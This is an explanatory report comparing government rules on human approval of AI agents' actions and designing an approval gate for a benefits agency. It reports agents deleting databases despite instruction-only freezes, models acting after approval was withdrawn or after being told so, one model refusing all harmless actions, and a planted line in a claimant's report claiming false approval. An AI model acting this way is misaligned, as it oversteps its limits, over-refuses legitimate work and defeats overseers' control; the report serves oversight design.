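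Their theory fits a caseworker imperfectly, because it concerns a person who writes an agent's instructions, and they leave institutions with several decision-makers for later work. The theory also depends on the employer accepting the excuse. A caseworker facing a disciplinary hearing may not be reassured by the distinction between explaining and being blamed.

Removing names from the log would create its own problems. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), drawing on work by Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, lists several kinds of responsibility gap. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened, or nobody in a position to prevent it. An agency without a named approver could easily have all of these gaps. Rosenbacke and colleagues defend names on similar grounds, since decisions otherwise disappear into committees. But they want the named person to be senior, and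 the record to include the evidence and any warnings. They also want reviewers to judge the decision by what was known at the time, not by how it turned out. They write that "the name is decoration" if the record cannot lead to any change.

Elish's objection is therefore much stronger when the named approver lacks the other five conditions. It also suggests that the agency could log, beside the approver's name, which documents she opened, how long she spent on the letter, how many other letters she handled that hour and who set her target. An investigator who read that entry for the cleaner's letter would probably investigate the manager first.

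## What do government rules require?

Government rules on AI differ over when a human must be involved. Some require it before an agent changes a record, sends a letter or takes another state-changing action. Others require it when AI influences an important decision about someone, whatever the software does next. The cleaner's case involves both, because the agency decides that she owes money and then writes to tell her.

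Most recent rules on agents start from the action. Examples are the Government of Canada's guide, the State of Oklahoma's standard and the framework from Singapore's IMDA. IMDA first published its framework in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports an update on 20 May, and IMDA revised that version (1.5) again on 5 June. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), the federal government's technology adviser, announced its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* on 4 June (DTA, 2026). Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States also gave joint advice in May 2026, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*.

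Four other instruments start from the decision or the use of AI. The fourth of the ten principles in the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) concerns human control. US federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). Canada has a Directive on Automated Decision-Making as well as its guide on agents. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems.

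| Rule | Date | Status | What brings in a person | Main exceptions or limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government of Canada, agentic AI guide | Undated | Advisory | An agent is about to send, publish, approve, spend or update records | The impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible |
| DTA, addendum | June 2026 | Best practice guidance that agencies are expected to apply | Irreversible or high-risk actions | A person may watch and intervene instead of approving beforehand |
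| State of Oklahoma, agent standard | 30 July 2026 | Binding on state agencies | Ten listed actions, including changing official records and sending external communications | Pre-approved actions within an "action authority envelope"; irreversible actions with tested rollback or remediation |
| IMDA, framework | January 2026; version 1.5 in May | Advisory, for organisations in general | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Each organisation sets its own checkpoints |
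| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | May 2026 | Advisory | High-impact actions, and actions where an error is costly | Agents should do only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
| UK Government, Playbook | 10 February 2025 | Advisory | High-risk decisions that AI influences | Services that must respond instantly, with human control at other stages |
| Executive Office of the President, M-25-21 | 3 April 2025 | Binding on federal agencies | High-impact uses of AI | Waivers; national security systems |
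| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force since 2019 | Binding on federal departments | Decisions at the two higher impact levels | Systems may decide alone at the two lower levels |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Law | High-risk systems | Prior confirmation is compulsory only for remote biometric identification |

### Rules triggered by the action

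Canada's exception is narrow because the word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on the department. Consistent performance over time may indicate that less risk remains, but the department still has to monitor the agent. Approval may not be enough for some irreversible actions. The Government of Canada wants legal reviews to identify cases where a department should not use an agent at all because nobody can fully undo its actions.

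The Australian wording is looser than the table may suggest. Criterion AGT.1.2, which the DTA lists among the things agencies "must" do, requires oversight by either a human in the loop or a human on the loop. It includes "enabling human intervention processes for irreversible or high-risk actions". An agency could satisfy this with a supervisor who can pause the system but doesn't see letters before they go out. The DTA's introduction to the addendum gives a human on the loop as its example of suitable oversight.

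The DTA says Australian agencies "should" maintain approvals for an agent's use of high-impact tools and design the workflow so that the agent cannot bypass them. Under this wording, a benefits agency that treats its letter service as a high-impact tool could have a caseworker approve every letter, or it could approve the agent's access to the service once and never review it again.

The legal force of "must" is also uncertain, because the DTA describes the whole addendum as best practice guidance. The word probably marks the criteria an agency has to meet if it claims to follow the standard, without creating a separate legal duty.

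Whether a human on the loop is adequate depends largely on the length of the recovery window. If the benefits agency holds its letters overnight, a supervisor has several hours to stop one, whereas a supervisor at PocketOS would have had nine seconds to intervene.

The cyber agencies are stricter about where organisations should use agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this rules out the benefits agent, which handles people's addresses and earnings and can reduce their income.

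The same document also recommends prior human approval for high-impact actions, and checkpoints wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as when an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. This is compatible with the recommendation to use agents only for low-risk work if approval serves as a second barrier, in case an agent strays into something more serious. The agencies want mechanisms that prevent an agent from moving into higher-risk activities by itself.

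They worry about attackers at least as much as about honest mistakes. In one of their scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. Nobody notices for some time, because the logs seem to show a trusted agent doing its job. A person who had to approve each payment might have interrupted the attack.

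That protection fails if the agent chooses which actions need approval, since whoever controls the agent then controls the choice. The cyber agencies therefore leave the choice to the people who design or operate the system. They accept approval by other agents for moderate-stakes actions, but want both agreement among several agents and a person's approval for high-stakes ones. In a benefits agency, a second agent could compare the cleaner's report with the proposed entry before a caseworker sees either, though an agent built on the same model as the first might misread the report in the same way.

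A month after this advice, the DTA described high-volume, rules-based work as a promising use for agents. This suggests a disagreement within the Australian government, though perhaps a small one. Lucy Poole, the DTA's deputy chief executive, gave two examples: collecting data for compliance reviews, and assembling information so that staff can approve applications efficiently. Staff still make the decision in at least the second example.

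Singapore's IMDA also suggests requiring approval when an agent behaves unusually, such as by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users could set their own limits too, such as on purchase size. A benefits agency could hold any repayment demand that is more than twice the usual amount. This would catch some demands caused by misreading monthly pay as weekly pay, but it would miss wrong demands for ordinary sums. IMDA prefers selected checkpoints because it considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale.

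### Rules triggered by the decision

The UK Playbook requires more of an agency that relies on AI advice than of one that only wants to use AI to send letters. Principle 4 requires humans to validate "any high-risk decisions influenced by AI". The word "influenced" is broad enough to cover a caseworker who adopts a recommendation from a program that never changes a record, as well as an agent that makes the whole decision.

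Principle 4 does not define a high-risk decision, so departments have some room to classify their own work. It also allows for services such as chatbots, where nobody can review an answer before the user receives it. For these services, departments must maintain human control by testing before launch, checking the live service regularly, and giving users a way to report problems and get a human review. A benefits agency could hardly use this exception for repayment letters, because it does not need to send them within seconds.

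DSIT's *AI Insights Integrated Agents* states the department's concern that agents should make no critical decisions "without human expert insight". That could mean that an expert approves each decision, or that experts helped to write the agent's instructions, which would protect the cleaner much less.

In the United States, memo M-25-21 from the Executive Office of the President requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use, but agencies have no general duty to have a person approve every action. An agency's chief AI officer can waive safeguards in writing. If an agency cannot adequately reduce the risks, it must stop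 using the AI.

The memorandum covers the functions that use or rely on AI, not the entire computer system around them. Suppose a federal benefits agency has an agent that reads earnings reports, while an older program calculates the debt and prints the letter. The memorandum clearly covers the agent's reading. It covers the older program to the extent that the program relies on that reading, and an agency that wanted to avoid the safeguards might dispute how much it does. The memorandum does not cover state agencies, which is one reason standards such as Oklahoma's matter.

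Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Departments assess each system and assign it one of four impact levels. At Levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The levels depend partly on whether a decision's effects can be reversed. The effects of a Level I decision are usually brief and reversible, while those of a Level IV decision are irreversible and perpetual.

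The Directive and the agentic AI guide can give different results for the same case. If a department assessed a small repayment demand at Level II, the Directive would let the system decide alone. The guide would still have someone review the demand letter before the agent sent it, because a letter is not trivially reversible. Because the guide is advisory, a department could skip the review without breaking the binding Directive, but it would then have to explain why it did not follow the guide.

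The EU AI Act is the only one of the nine with detailed requirements for the people who oversee a system. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI so that its overseers can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, so the Act would probably cover the cleaner's letter.

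Even so, Article 14 does not generally require approval before an action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For a benefits agent, it might be enough that a person can override and stop it, if this suits the system's risks and autonomy.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The proposed change to Article 22 of the GDPR is a separate measure.

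### What each approach misses

Rules based on actions are easier to enforce with software than rules based on risk, because every tool call passes through a program that can detect "send letter" and hold it. No program can detect a high-risk decision as reliably, so someone has to work out beforehand which cases count as high-risk and keep the list up to date. This advantage is smaller with "computer use" agents, because their clicks are harder to sort by effect.

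Rules based on actions also cover harm that involves no real decision, such as disclosing a person's new address to a former partner. However, they require many reviews. The benefits agency makes 2,000 changes to records a day, and many are routine, such as a new telephone number.

Action-based rules can miss an agent's failure to act. Suppose a claimant reports that her hours have fallen, and the agent wrongly concludes that her benefit should stay the same. The agent changes no earnings figure and sends no letter, so a caseworker may have nothing to approve, yet the claimant loses money every month. A rule about decisions could catch this, because "no change" is a decision about her entitlement. An agency that follows an action-based rule can partly fix the problem by treating the closure of a report as an action.

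Oklahoma combines the two approaches. Its ten triggers include making or materially influencing a legally binding decision, and affecting someone's eligibility for benefits, services, employment or a licence. They also include plain actions: modifying official records, sending external communications, approving payments, committing state funds, starting a procurement, managing user accounts, deploying code, and using sensitive data beyond an approved purpose. The combination is sensible, but other parts of the standard make it unclear what "approval" means.

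### Oklahoma's autonomy levels and authority envelope

Oklahoma's chief information officer (CIO) assigns every agent a level from 0 to 5. The table applies the levels to the benefits agency.

| Level | What the benefits agent could do | Who approves its deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Observe | Find and summarise the rule on part-time earnings | Agency business owner |
| 1, Recommend | Suggest a new earnings figure | Agency business owner |
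| 2, Prepare | Draft the record entry and the letter, then wait for approval | Business owner and technical owner |
| 3, Execute | Update approved records and send approved letters under fixed rules | Business owner, technical owner, an agency executive and the CIO |
| 4, Orchestrate | Coordinate steps across the record, letter and payment systems | As for Level 3 |
| 5, Delegate | Create other agents or pass work to them | As for Level 3 |

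The level depends on the most autonomy the agent is allowed, whatever its supplier calls it. An agent that drafts thousands of letters for approval but may send one type without approval belongs at Level 3 or above. The hypothetical benefits agent works across the record system and the letter service, so it would probably be at Level 4. If it held each entry and letter for a caseworker to approve, it would drop to Level 2.

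Agencies have an administrative reason to prefer Level 2, because Level 3 and above require more signatures and documentation of how an attacker might misuse the agent. A manager in a hurry may find it easier to keep a caseworker in the process than to get permission to do without one.

An authorised official approves an "action authority envelope" for agents that act by themselves. The envelope sets out the agent's autonomy level, the types of action it may take, the business rules and thresholds, the systems and data it may use, and when it must turn to a person. It also lists the actions that need further approval. Within these limits, the agent may take pre-approved actions without asking each time.

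This appears to conflict with the ten triggers. The State of Oklahoma requires human approval before an agent modifies official records or sends external communications, but an "Execute" agent updates approved records and sends approved communications "with limited human interaction".

On a strict reading, the ten triggers override the envelope, because the official who approves the envelope need not approve individual actions "unless required by law, policy, risk classification" or the agent's own limits, and the standard is itself a policy. But then an agent could never change an official record by itself at any level, and "Execute" would differ from "Prepare" mainly in minor matters such as creating tickets and scheduling meetings.

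The standard can be read leniently, so that the envelope counts as the approval, but this reading is hard to reconcile with the list of prohibited uses. In its favour, a rule about what must happen "before an AI Agent may" do something can refer to permission for a whole class of actions. The standard's provision on irreversible actions refers to approval for "each individual action", so the drafters could have used the stricter wording here too. But if the envelope always counted, one signature could cover a year of benefit decisions, and the list says agents may not independently approve benefits or payments, or finalise legally significant decisions without authorised human approval.

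The most reasonable reading is that the envelope can count as approval for routine record changes and letters, but a person must approve each action that settles someone's entitlement or debt. A practical test is how much judgment about the individual is still needed once the envelope is in place.

For a change of telephone number, the envelope could let the agent copy a new number from a claimant's verified account, up to 300 times a day, and require it to stop if the number already belongs to another claimant. This leaves the agent very little to judge. In the cleaner's case, the agent must still work out from her own words how much she earns and how often, and the debt depends on the answer. Approving the envelope for letters like hers would repeat the problem of the lawyer who approves a template and never sees a case.

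A coding agent at the technology company Tencent uses a similar compromise. According to IMDA, an engineer's approval for the agent to edit files lasts for one session, while approval for a type of command can be permanent. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the system can prompt the engineer again. An envelope needs a similar check for actions that technically fit the rules but differ from what the approver had in mind.

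This interpretation of Oklahoma's text is an inference, and the CIO may take a stricter view. Before they deploy an agent, agencies have to list in writing the actions that need human approval, so they can raise the question then. Without a published interpretation, two agencies might get different answers.

### Irreversible actions without individual approval

The second difficulty is that the standard allows an agent to take irreversible actions if the agency has "a documented and tested rollback or remediation capability". If the agency could fully undo or remedy an action, that action would not be irreversible under Oklahoma's own definition.

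One solution is to conclude that no irreversible action can ever meet the condition, so every such action needs individual approval. This would protect claimants well, but it would leave the permission with no purpose, which its drafters probably did not intend.

The better reading gives weight to the word "fully" in the definition. An action is irreversible if the agency cannot undo all of its effects, and the required capability may undo only some of them. The standard's preceding sentence supports this reading because it calls for a procedure sufficient to "undo or remediate" an agent's actions. Remediation can include a correction, a refund or an apology.

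The benefits agency could write a procedure to find everyone who received a wrong demand letter, stop collection the same day, telephone them and refund any money within a week. It could test the procedure by sending dummy demands to staff volunteers. The test would show whether the agency could trace the letters and pay the refunds on time, but not whether a real claimant had meanwhile taken out a loan or given up her job.

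On this reading, Oklahoma accepts some residual loss and sets no limit on how much. A sensible agency would set its own limit and use the permission only for irreversible actions that do little lasting harm. With the invented figures used earlier, prior approval costs more than it saves when the residual loss from an error is below about £167. The loss from a mistaken reminder about office hours would be well below that, but the loss from a mistaken demand for two months of benefit probably would not.

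The permission also does not exempt an action on the list of ten from any approval that list requires, even if the agency has a tested remedy. A repayment letter is an external communication and part of a legally significant decision, so there are reasons to have someone approve it besides its irreversibility.

The rule has a less obvious weakness when a person must approve each action individually, because the agency then does not need a tested remedy. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, as assumed earlier, eight wrong actions a day still take effect. The standard separately requires a documented rollback procedure "as applicable", but apparently does not require the agency to test it. An agency would be wise to do so anyway, since claimants need the procedure most when a reviewer has approved a wrong action.

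### One overpayment letter under three rules

Suppose the agent has again recorded the cleaner's income as 400 a week instead of 400 a month, and has prepared a letter asking her to repay two months of benefit. The printing contractor will collect the day's letters this evening.

If the agency follows the Government of Canada's guide, a caseworker reviews the record change and the letter before either takes effect. The exception does not apply, because the benefit cut is not low-impact and nobody can trivially reverse a letter the cleaner has read. The guide does not specify which documents the caseworker must see. If she sees only the agent's summary, she may well approve the wrong figure.

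Under the DTA's criterion, the agent can change the record and put the letter in the print queue by itself, as long as someone oversees it and can intervene. The supervisor has until the evening to notice one wrong letter among 2,000. If she misses it, the letter goes out, even though the agency may have followed the criterion. The result would be the same as in Canada if the agency also adopted the recommendation on high-impact tools and required approval for each use.

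Under Principle 4 of the UK Government's Playbook, the agency has to decide whether the demand is a high-risk decision. Two months of income is a large sum for someone on benefits, so the demand probably is high-risk, but an agency might treat debts below a certain amount as low-risk and let the agent handle them. If a caseworker validates the decision, she has to consider whether the cleaner owes the money, which should lead her to the mistake in the earnings figure. Asking her to validate the decision may therefore direct her attention better than asking her to approve a letter.

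The order changes if the agent makes its mistake later. Suppose the debt is correct and a caseworker has approved it, but the agent then writes a letter with the wrong appeal deadline. The British principle is already satisfied, because a human has validated the decision. In Australia, the supervisor might spot the wrong date in the queue. Only the Canadian guide clearly calls for another review, because sending the letter is a separate state-changing action.

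An agency could meet all three by showing the caseworker the cleaner's report, the proposed entry and the finished letter together, and holding the letter until she had approved both the debt and the wording. Most of the extra time would go on reading the letter, which takes about a minute.

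## How is an approval step built into a workflow?

An approval step comes between an AI agent's request for an action and the execution of that action. A program outside the model, here called the gate, receives every tool call. It holds the calls that need approval and executes them only after an authorised person agrees. The gate is rule-based software with no language model, so a persuasive sentence in a claimant's report has no effect on it.

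### One letter through the gate

At ten in the morning the agent finishes the cleaner's case, again misreading 400 a month as 400 a week. It generates one tool call that contains the new earnings figure and the complete repayment letter. Only the gate has the passwords needed to change the claimant database and use the letter service, so the tool call has not yet changed the record or sent the letter.

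The gate looks up the action in a table that agency staff maintain. The table lists each action's effects and whether it needs approval. A demand for money needs approval. If the action isn't in the table, the gate refuses it, as IMDA recommends when an agent tries something new that the organisation's approval policy doesn't cover. The agent doesn't help classify the action, because an agent that misreads a wage could also misjudge a risk.

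A caseworker now sees a preview that shows the cleaner's own sentence about her job, with a link to the full report, and her old and new earnings side by side. The letter appears below, exactly as the contractor would print it, along with a line stating how far her benefit will fall, how much she must repay, and when the letter will be sent. The gate builds this preview from the data it is about to send, because a description written by the agent might not match the letter the caseworker is approving.

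IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear instead of attaching long logs, and including useful details such as the risk of the action. For high-risk actions, the system can require the reviewer to write a reason before approving or rejecting. Tencent's coding agent explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects. A similar explanation would help a benefits caseworker with a long calculation, but the model may repeat its mistake in the explanation, so the caseworker still needs the source document.

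If she notices the words "a month", she corrects the entry. The gate must then discard the original proposal, recalculate the debt and show her a new preview. In this case no debt remains, so there is no letter to send. If the original remained available, she could release it by accident, much as the medical summariser in London saved the wrong version of a patient's record.

Suppose instead that the cleaner does earn 400 a week, and the caseworker approves the letter. The gate stores her name, an expiry time of six that evening, and a fingerprint of what she approved. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the contents, and changing even one digit of the debt changes the code. The gate also records which facts in the record she relied on, and gives the approval a number that works only once.

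Just before it acts, the gate checks all of this again. In pseudocode:

```
when the agent requests an action:
    look up its effects in the staff's table
    if forbidden or not listed: refuse, log, alert staff
    if approval is needed:
        show source document, exact change, exact letter
        wait for an answer until the deadline
        if refused or no answer: log, pass case to a caseworker, end
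        store approval: fingerprint, facts relied on,
                        approver, expiry, single-use number

to carry out the action, as one indivisible operation:
    if approval is needed, check that it is
            unused, unexpired and not withdrawn,
            its fingerprint matches the contents,
            and the facts relied on have not changed
    if any check fails: refuse, log, ask again
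    otherwise: mark approval used, change record, queue letter
    log the result
```

"Indivisible" means that either all of the final steps happen or none do. The single-use number protects against duplicate demands caused by a common technical fault. If the connection drops just after the cleaner's letter enters the queue, the software may get no confirmation and try again.

The gate writes the result to a log that the agent cannot change. The Government of Canada advises recording the tool, the time, the outcome and the type of data passed, but keeping the actual values only when oversight, security or the integrity of the programme requires them. A repayment letter probably meets that condition, because an investigator would need to see which figure the caseworker approved. The log should include refusals as well as approvals, since an auditor will want to see both.

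### When an approval has to lapse

An approval covers particular contents in particular circumstances. If the caseworker approves the letter at ten and the agent rewrites a paragraph at eleven, nobody has approved the new paragraph. The facts can also change after approval. If the cleaner sends a payslip at noon that shows lower earnings, the approved letter will demand too much.

Software companies have made this mistake repeatedly. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about since-fixed faults in three AI agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In one of these, a user approved a command, and the product ran it with additional instructions that the screen had not shown. In the other five, the product still accepted an approval after something relevant had changed, such as the contents of an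 approved script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, OpenClaw, so they can't be used to estimate how often approvals fail.

Even if software checks an approval just before acting, the approval can be withdrawn before the action takes place. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the approvals and the records were in separate systems. Software that checked both before writing stopped changes whose approval had already been withdrawn, but not those whose approval was withdrawn between the check and the write. The approval system can prevent this by issuing a short-lived permit for that exact change, which the record system uses up as it writes. A caseworker who changes her mind while the permit is valid may still be too late, so the permit should last no longer than necessary. On average, Santos-Grueiro's checks took less than a millisecond longer than a simpler authorisation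 program, in an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

Carrying out one approved action can also invalidate the approval of the next. In another test, five language models each requested two changes to the same support ticket, and a person approved both while looking at the same version. The first change altered the ticket, so the second approval no longer matched it. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, made the second change anyway in all five cases. The benefits agency avoids this by treating the record update and its letter as one proposed action, with one preview and one approval.

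An approval that lapses too easily wastes reviewers' time. If the approval of a repayment letter depends on the whole record, a new telephone number cancels it. Santos-Grueiro found that conditions limited to the relevant facts let through nine harmless cases that broader conditions had blocked. For the cleaner's letter, the relevant facts include her earnings, pay period, employment dates and address. Someone has to write that list, and the gate can't detect an omission. If the list leaves out the address, the approval stays valid when she moves, and the letter can go to her old home.

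### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a control

Telling the agent never to send a repayment letter without approval would save the agency this work, but nothing in the software would then prevent the agent from sending one unapproved. A language model treats an instruction as text that influences what it generates next, and it usually complies. IMDA prefers approvals enforced by the system to instructions in the prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget". Replit's coding agent deleted a database during a freeze that was imposed on the agent only by an instruction.

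Santos-Grueiro tested how models behave when they know the rule and the circumstances change. Each of five models worked through 18 synthetic tasks that ended in a lasting change to a record or another system. The prompt allowed that change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the person in charge withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The model received a notice of this in some runs and no signal in others.

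| Model | Unauthorised changes without a signal | Unauthorised changes with a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The middle column makes the models look worse than it should, because in 22 of the 36 runs they had no way to discover the change, so any model that finished the task broke the rule. In the 14 runs where reading the record again would have revealed the change, the four models with complete results still made between 8 and 13 unauthorised changes each. Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter blocked the rest of its runs. This is a single-author preprint with invented tasks, so the percentages may not apply to a real agency.

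The hidden changes are a strong argument for a gate, however good the model is. Even an agent that follows every instruction cannot comply with a withdrawal that is hidden from it, but the gate can check for one at the moment of writing. Instructions and notices still seem worth having, based on the right-hand column, because they reduce the number of bad proposals that reach a reviewer.

A separate test shows a problem with leaving the decision to the model. When Santos-Grueiro told the models directly that an approval was no longer valid, Qwen still went ahead in 207 of 215 cases. GPT did so in only 4, but it also refused all 54 harmless actions in the comparison group. An agency that relied on GPT to make this decision would still send a few letters by mistake while failing to send any of the valid ones.

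Another reason to put the limits outside the model is that outside documents can mislead it. A claimant's report could contain a hidden line stating that a supervisor has already approved a payment. Even if the model treats this line as true, the gate blocks the payment because its own records contain no approval.

### Permissions, limits and a way to stop

The gate is useful only if the agent has no other route to the letter service. The simplest precaution is a draft-only account, which can read records and save drafts but cannot send or publish anything. The Canadian guide recommends giving agents read-only access by default and adding permission to act for a specific step when the work requires it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest issuing credentials only when an agent needs them for a high-impact action. PocketOS might have kept its database online if the token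 its agent found had worked for only one task instead of the whole account.

Each agent also needs its own identity. If the benefits agent used a caseworker's login, the log would show her changing 2,000 records a day, and the agent could approve its own letters in her name. The cyber agencies want every agent to have separate cryptographic keys and an entry in a register, and unregistered agents to be denied access. IMDA adds that the identity should be traceable to a responsible person or department, and that nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. When the responsible person leaves, Canada wants the agent paused, switched off or reassigned.

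A system has to check an agent's permissions for each request. In one of the cyber agencies' scenarios, a customer support system checks an agent's access only at startup. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps using the old permission to reach account functions that should have required a new check.

Capping the number of actions limits the damage from errors that every other check misses. Suppose the benefits agent normally proposes about 150 repayment demands a day, and the gate stops accepting them at 200. After a software update, the agent starts misreading every monthly wage and would propose 800 demands in a day. The gate holds back 600, and the sudden stop alerts staff to the problem. Some of the 200 may already be in the post, so the cap should be close to the usual daily number. The cap also prevents a queue that reviewers could only clear by hurrying.

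For the most serious actions, such as stopping payments to thousands of people or permanently deleting a case file, the gate can require two approvers. If each caught 60% of errors and they worked independently, only 16% of errors would get past both (0.4 × 0.4). In practice more would probably get through, because two people who read the same misleading summary tend to miss the same thing, and each may rely on the other to catch mistakes. The gate can make the two reviews more independent by hiding the first decision until the second person has made theirs. A second approver doubles the review time, so this requirement would be hard to justify for routine letters.

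A stop switch has to work outside the agent, because typing "stop" into the agent's chat window only gives the model more text to interpret. At the benefits agency, the switch should disable the agent's credentials at the gate and freeze the print queue, since approved letters would otherwise go out after the agent had stopped and could not be recalled. The Australian Government requires agencies that follow its standard to set minimum technical requirements for such switches and connect them to operational controls. The Canadian guide suggests measuring how long it takes to pause the agent, how long it takes to fix the problem, and how many cases the problem affected.

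Finally, the gate needs a rule for when no one answers an approval request. IMDA and the cyber agencies favour stopping the action. If the cleaner's letter is still unanswered at its deadline, the gate holds it back and she keeps receiving her benefit. Stopping does more harm when the agent has proposed an increase, so the gate should send an unanswered request to another caseworker well before the payment date. Urgent help needs a different rule, as the earlier comparison of delay and residual loss showed.

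An agent also needs a permitted alternative when its request is refused. In Santos-Grueiro's coding tests, a protected system blocked agents from publishing to a live service after someone had withdrawn approval. Three of the models then published to an approved test area in 11 of 12 runs, because their instructions named it as the alternative. In a separate test, Qwen often repeated the refused request. The benefits agent could pass the case to a caseworker with a note, and the gate should block identical requests so that reviewers don't see the same letter repeatedly.

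### The draft that closed a ticket

The approval gate depends on an accurate table of effects. In the Canadian case, where an agent's drafted replies closed tickets, a table based on tool names would have been wrong. "Draft reply" and "route request" sound like harmless clerical steps, so the gate would have let them through, and the agent could have closed a case without calling a tool named "close ticket".

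Besides the draft-only mode and the automatic pause, the guide's remedy includes a short list of allowed actions and a tested procedure for reopening tickets. In the improved version of the story, a surge in demand still leads the agent to trigger closures, and employees still have to reopen the affected cases. The draft-only mode evidently did not prevent this side effect, but the pause and the reopening procedure kept the damage small. Because the story is only an illustration, it isn't evidence of how well these measures work in practice.

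Restricting the permissions on an agent's account may not stop it from causing a case to close. If a rule in the ticketing system automatically closes a case when the agent saves a reply, the system makes that change under its own account, so removing the agent's right to edit the status field would not prevent it. Staff have to switch off the rule for the agent's drafts or set the approval gate to treat saving a reply as closing a case.

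To find such effects, staff can run each tool in a test copy of the system and compare all fields, messages, and scheduled jobs before and after. They should repeat the test when someone changes the system's settings, since an administrator could switch on automatic closure long after the agent's launch.

The benefits agency could have a worse version of the same problem. Suppose an old program runs every night, looks for earnings that have gone up, calculates the overpayment and prints a demand. Using "Save earnings" then triggers a letter about twelve hours later. If the gate holds only calls to the letter service, it won't stop that letter, and the cleaner will receive a demand that no caseworker approved.

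### Making actions easier to reverse

An agency can reduce the number of actions that need prior approval by making more actions reversible. Each of the usual methods has a limit.

Version history should cover individual fields, so that a caseworker can restore the cleaner's old earnings figure without undoing later changes to her record. If the agent enters the wrong wage on the 3rd and the cleaner moves house on the 5th, restoring the whole record as it was on the 2nd would also bring back her old address. Version history cannot undo a payment calculated from the wrong figure, or correct the copies that other agencies have received.

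In a two-stage deletion, the agent can only mark a file as deleted. The file disappears from ordinary searches, but the system keeps it for a set period, for example 30 days, before a different account erases it. Railway's website used this method with a 48-hour delay, which PocketOS's agent bypassed. The method fails if nobody notices the file is missing before it is erased, and it can't reverse a decision that a caseworker made while the file was hidden. For the agency's own logs, the cyber agencies want a stricter rule, under which a person must approve any deletion request.

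Delayed sending holds a letter for a few hours or overnight, which helps only if the agency uses the time to check it. For example, the agency could ask the cleaner in her online account, "You told us you earn 400 a week. Is that right?" She knows the answer better than any caseworker, but not every claimant will see the message before the letter goes out. The delay offers no protection once the contractor has posted the letter, and it may do harm if the letter is about urgent help.

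When a step cannot be erased, a compensating action may counteract it. The idea comes from a 1987 paper on databases, *Sagas*, by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. They were concerned with long operations that would block other users if the database treated each as a single unit. A saga divides such an operation into smaller steps, T₁ to Tₙ, which take effect one at a time. Each step that may need undoing has a compensating step, C. If the operation fails after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

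T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

For the cleaner, T₁ changes the earnings, T₂ records the debt and T₃ sends the letter. If the letter service rejects the address, C₂ cancels the debt and C₁ restores the earnings. The letter itself has no good compensation, because C₃ would be a letter of correction, which could not undo the worry or pay the interest on a loan. The agency should therefore send the letter only after every other step has succeeded.

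A compensation doesn't restore the earlier state. A refund is a second payment, and anyone who saw the debt in the meantime may have acted on it. A saga also runs compensations only when software detects a failure. Software detects none in the case of the misread wage, so all three steps succeed and no compensation runs until a person finds the mistake.

With these methods in place, the agency could let the agent correct some records by itself and have staff check a sample before the next payment run. This works only for changes that trigger no letter or data exchange before that check. Repayment demands would still need approval beforehand.

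### A budget for irreversible actions

A gate that judges one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over hundreds of them. The running total of scores in *The Controllability Trap*, the paper on military AI agents, addresses this problem, and the paper calls the limit on that total an irreversibility budget. If ι(a) is the score of action a, the total after t actions is

I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

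The agent pauses when this total reaches the budget.

At the benefits agency, correcting a record might score 0.01, sending notice of a changed payment 0.04 and demanding repayment 0.2, with a budget of 5. After 40 corrections (0.4), 40 notices (1.6) and 15 demands (3.0), the total reaches 5 and the agent pauses. A caseworker can then read a sample of the letters before resetting the total.

In the paper's hypothetical scenario, eight surveillance drones watch a disputed river crossing. Each has a budget of 5, set by the military commander, and the group has a shared budget of 25. The shared budget is smaller than the eight individual budgets combined, so many small commitments by different drones can also force a pause. An enemy feeds the drones false sensor data, and one drone keeps watching a target that its commander has told it to ignore, using up some of its budget as it moves and sends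 reports. The paper reports no trial with real drones or any other agents.

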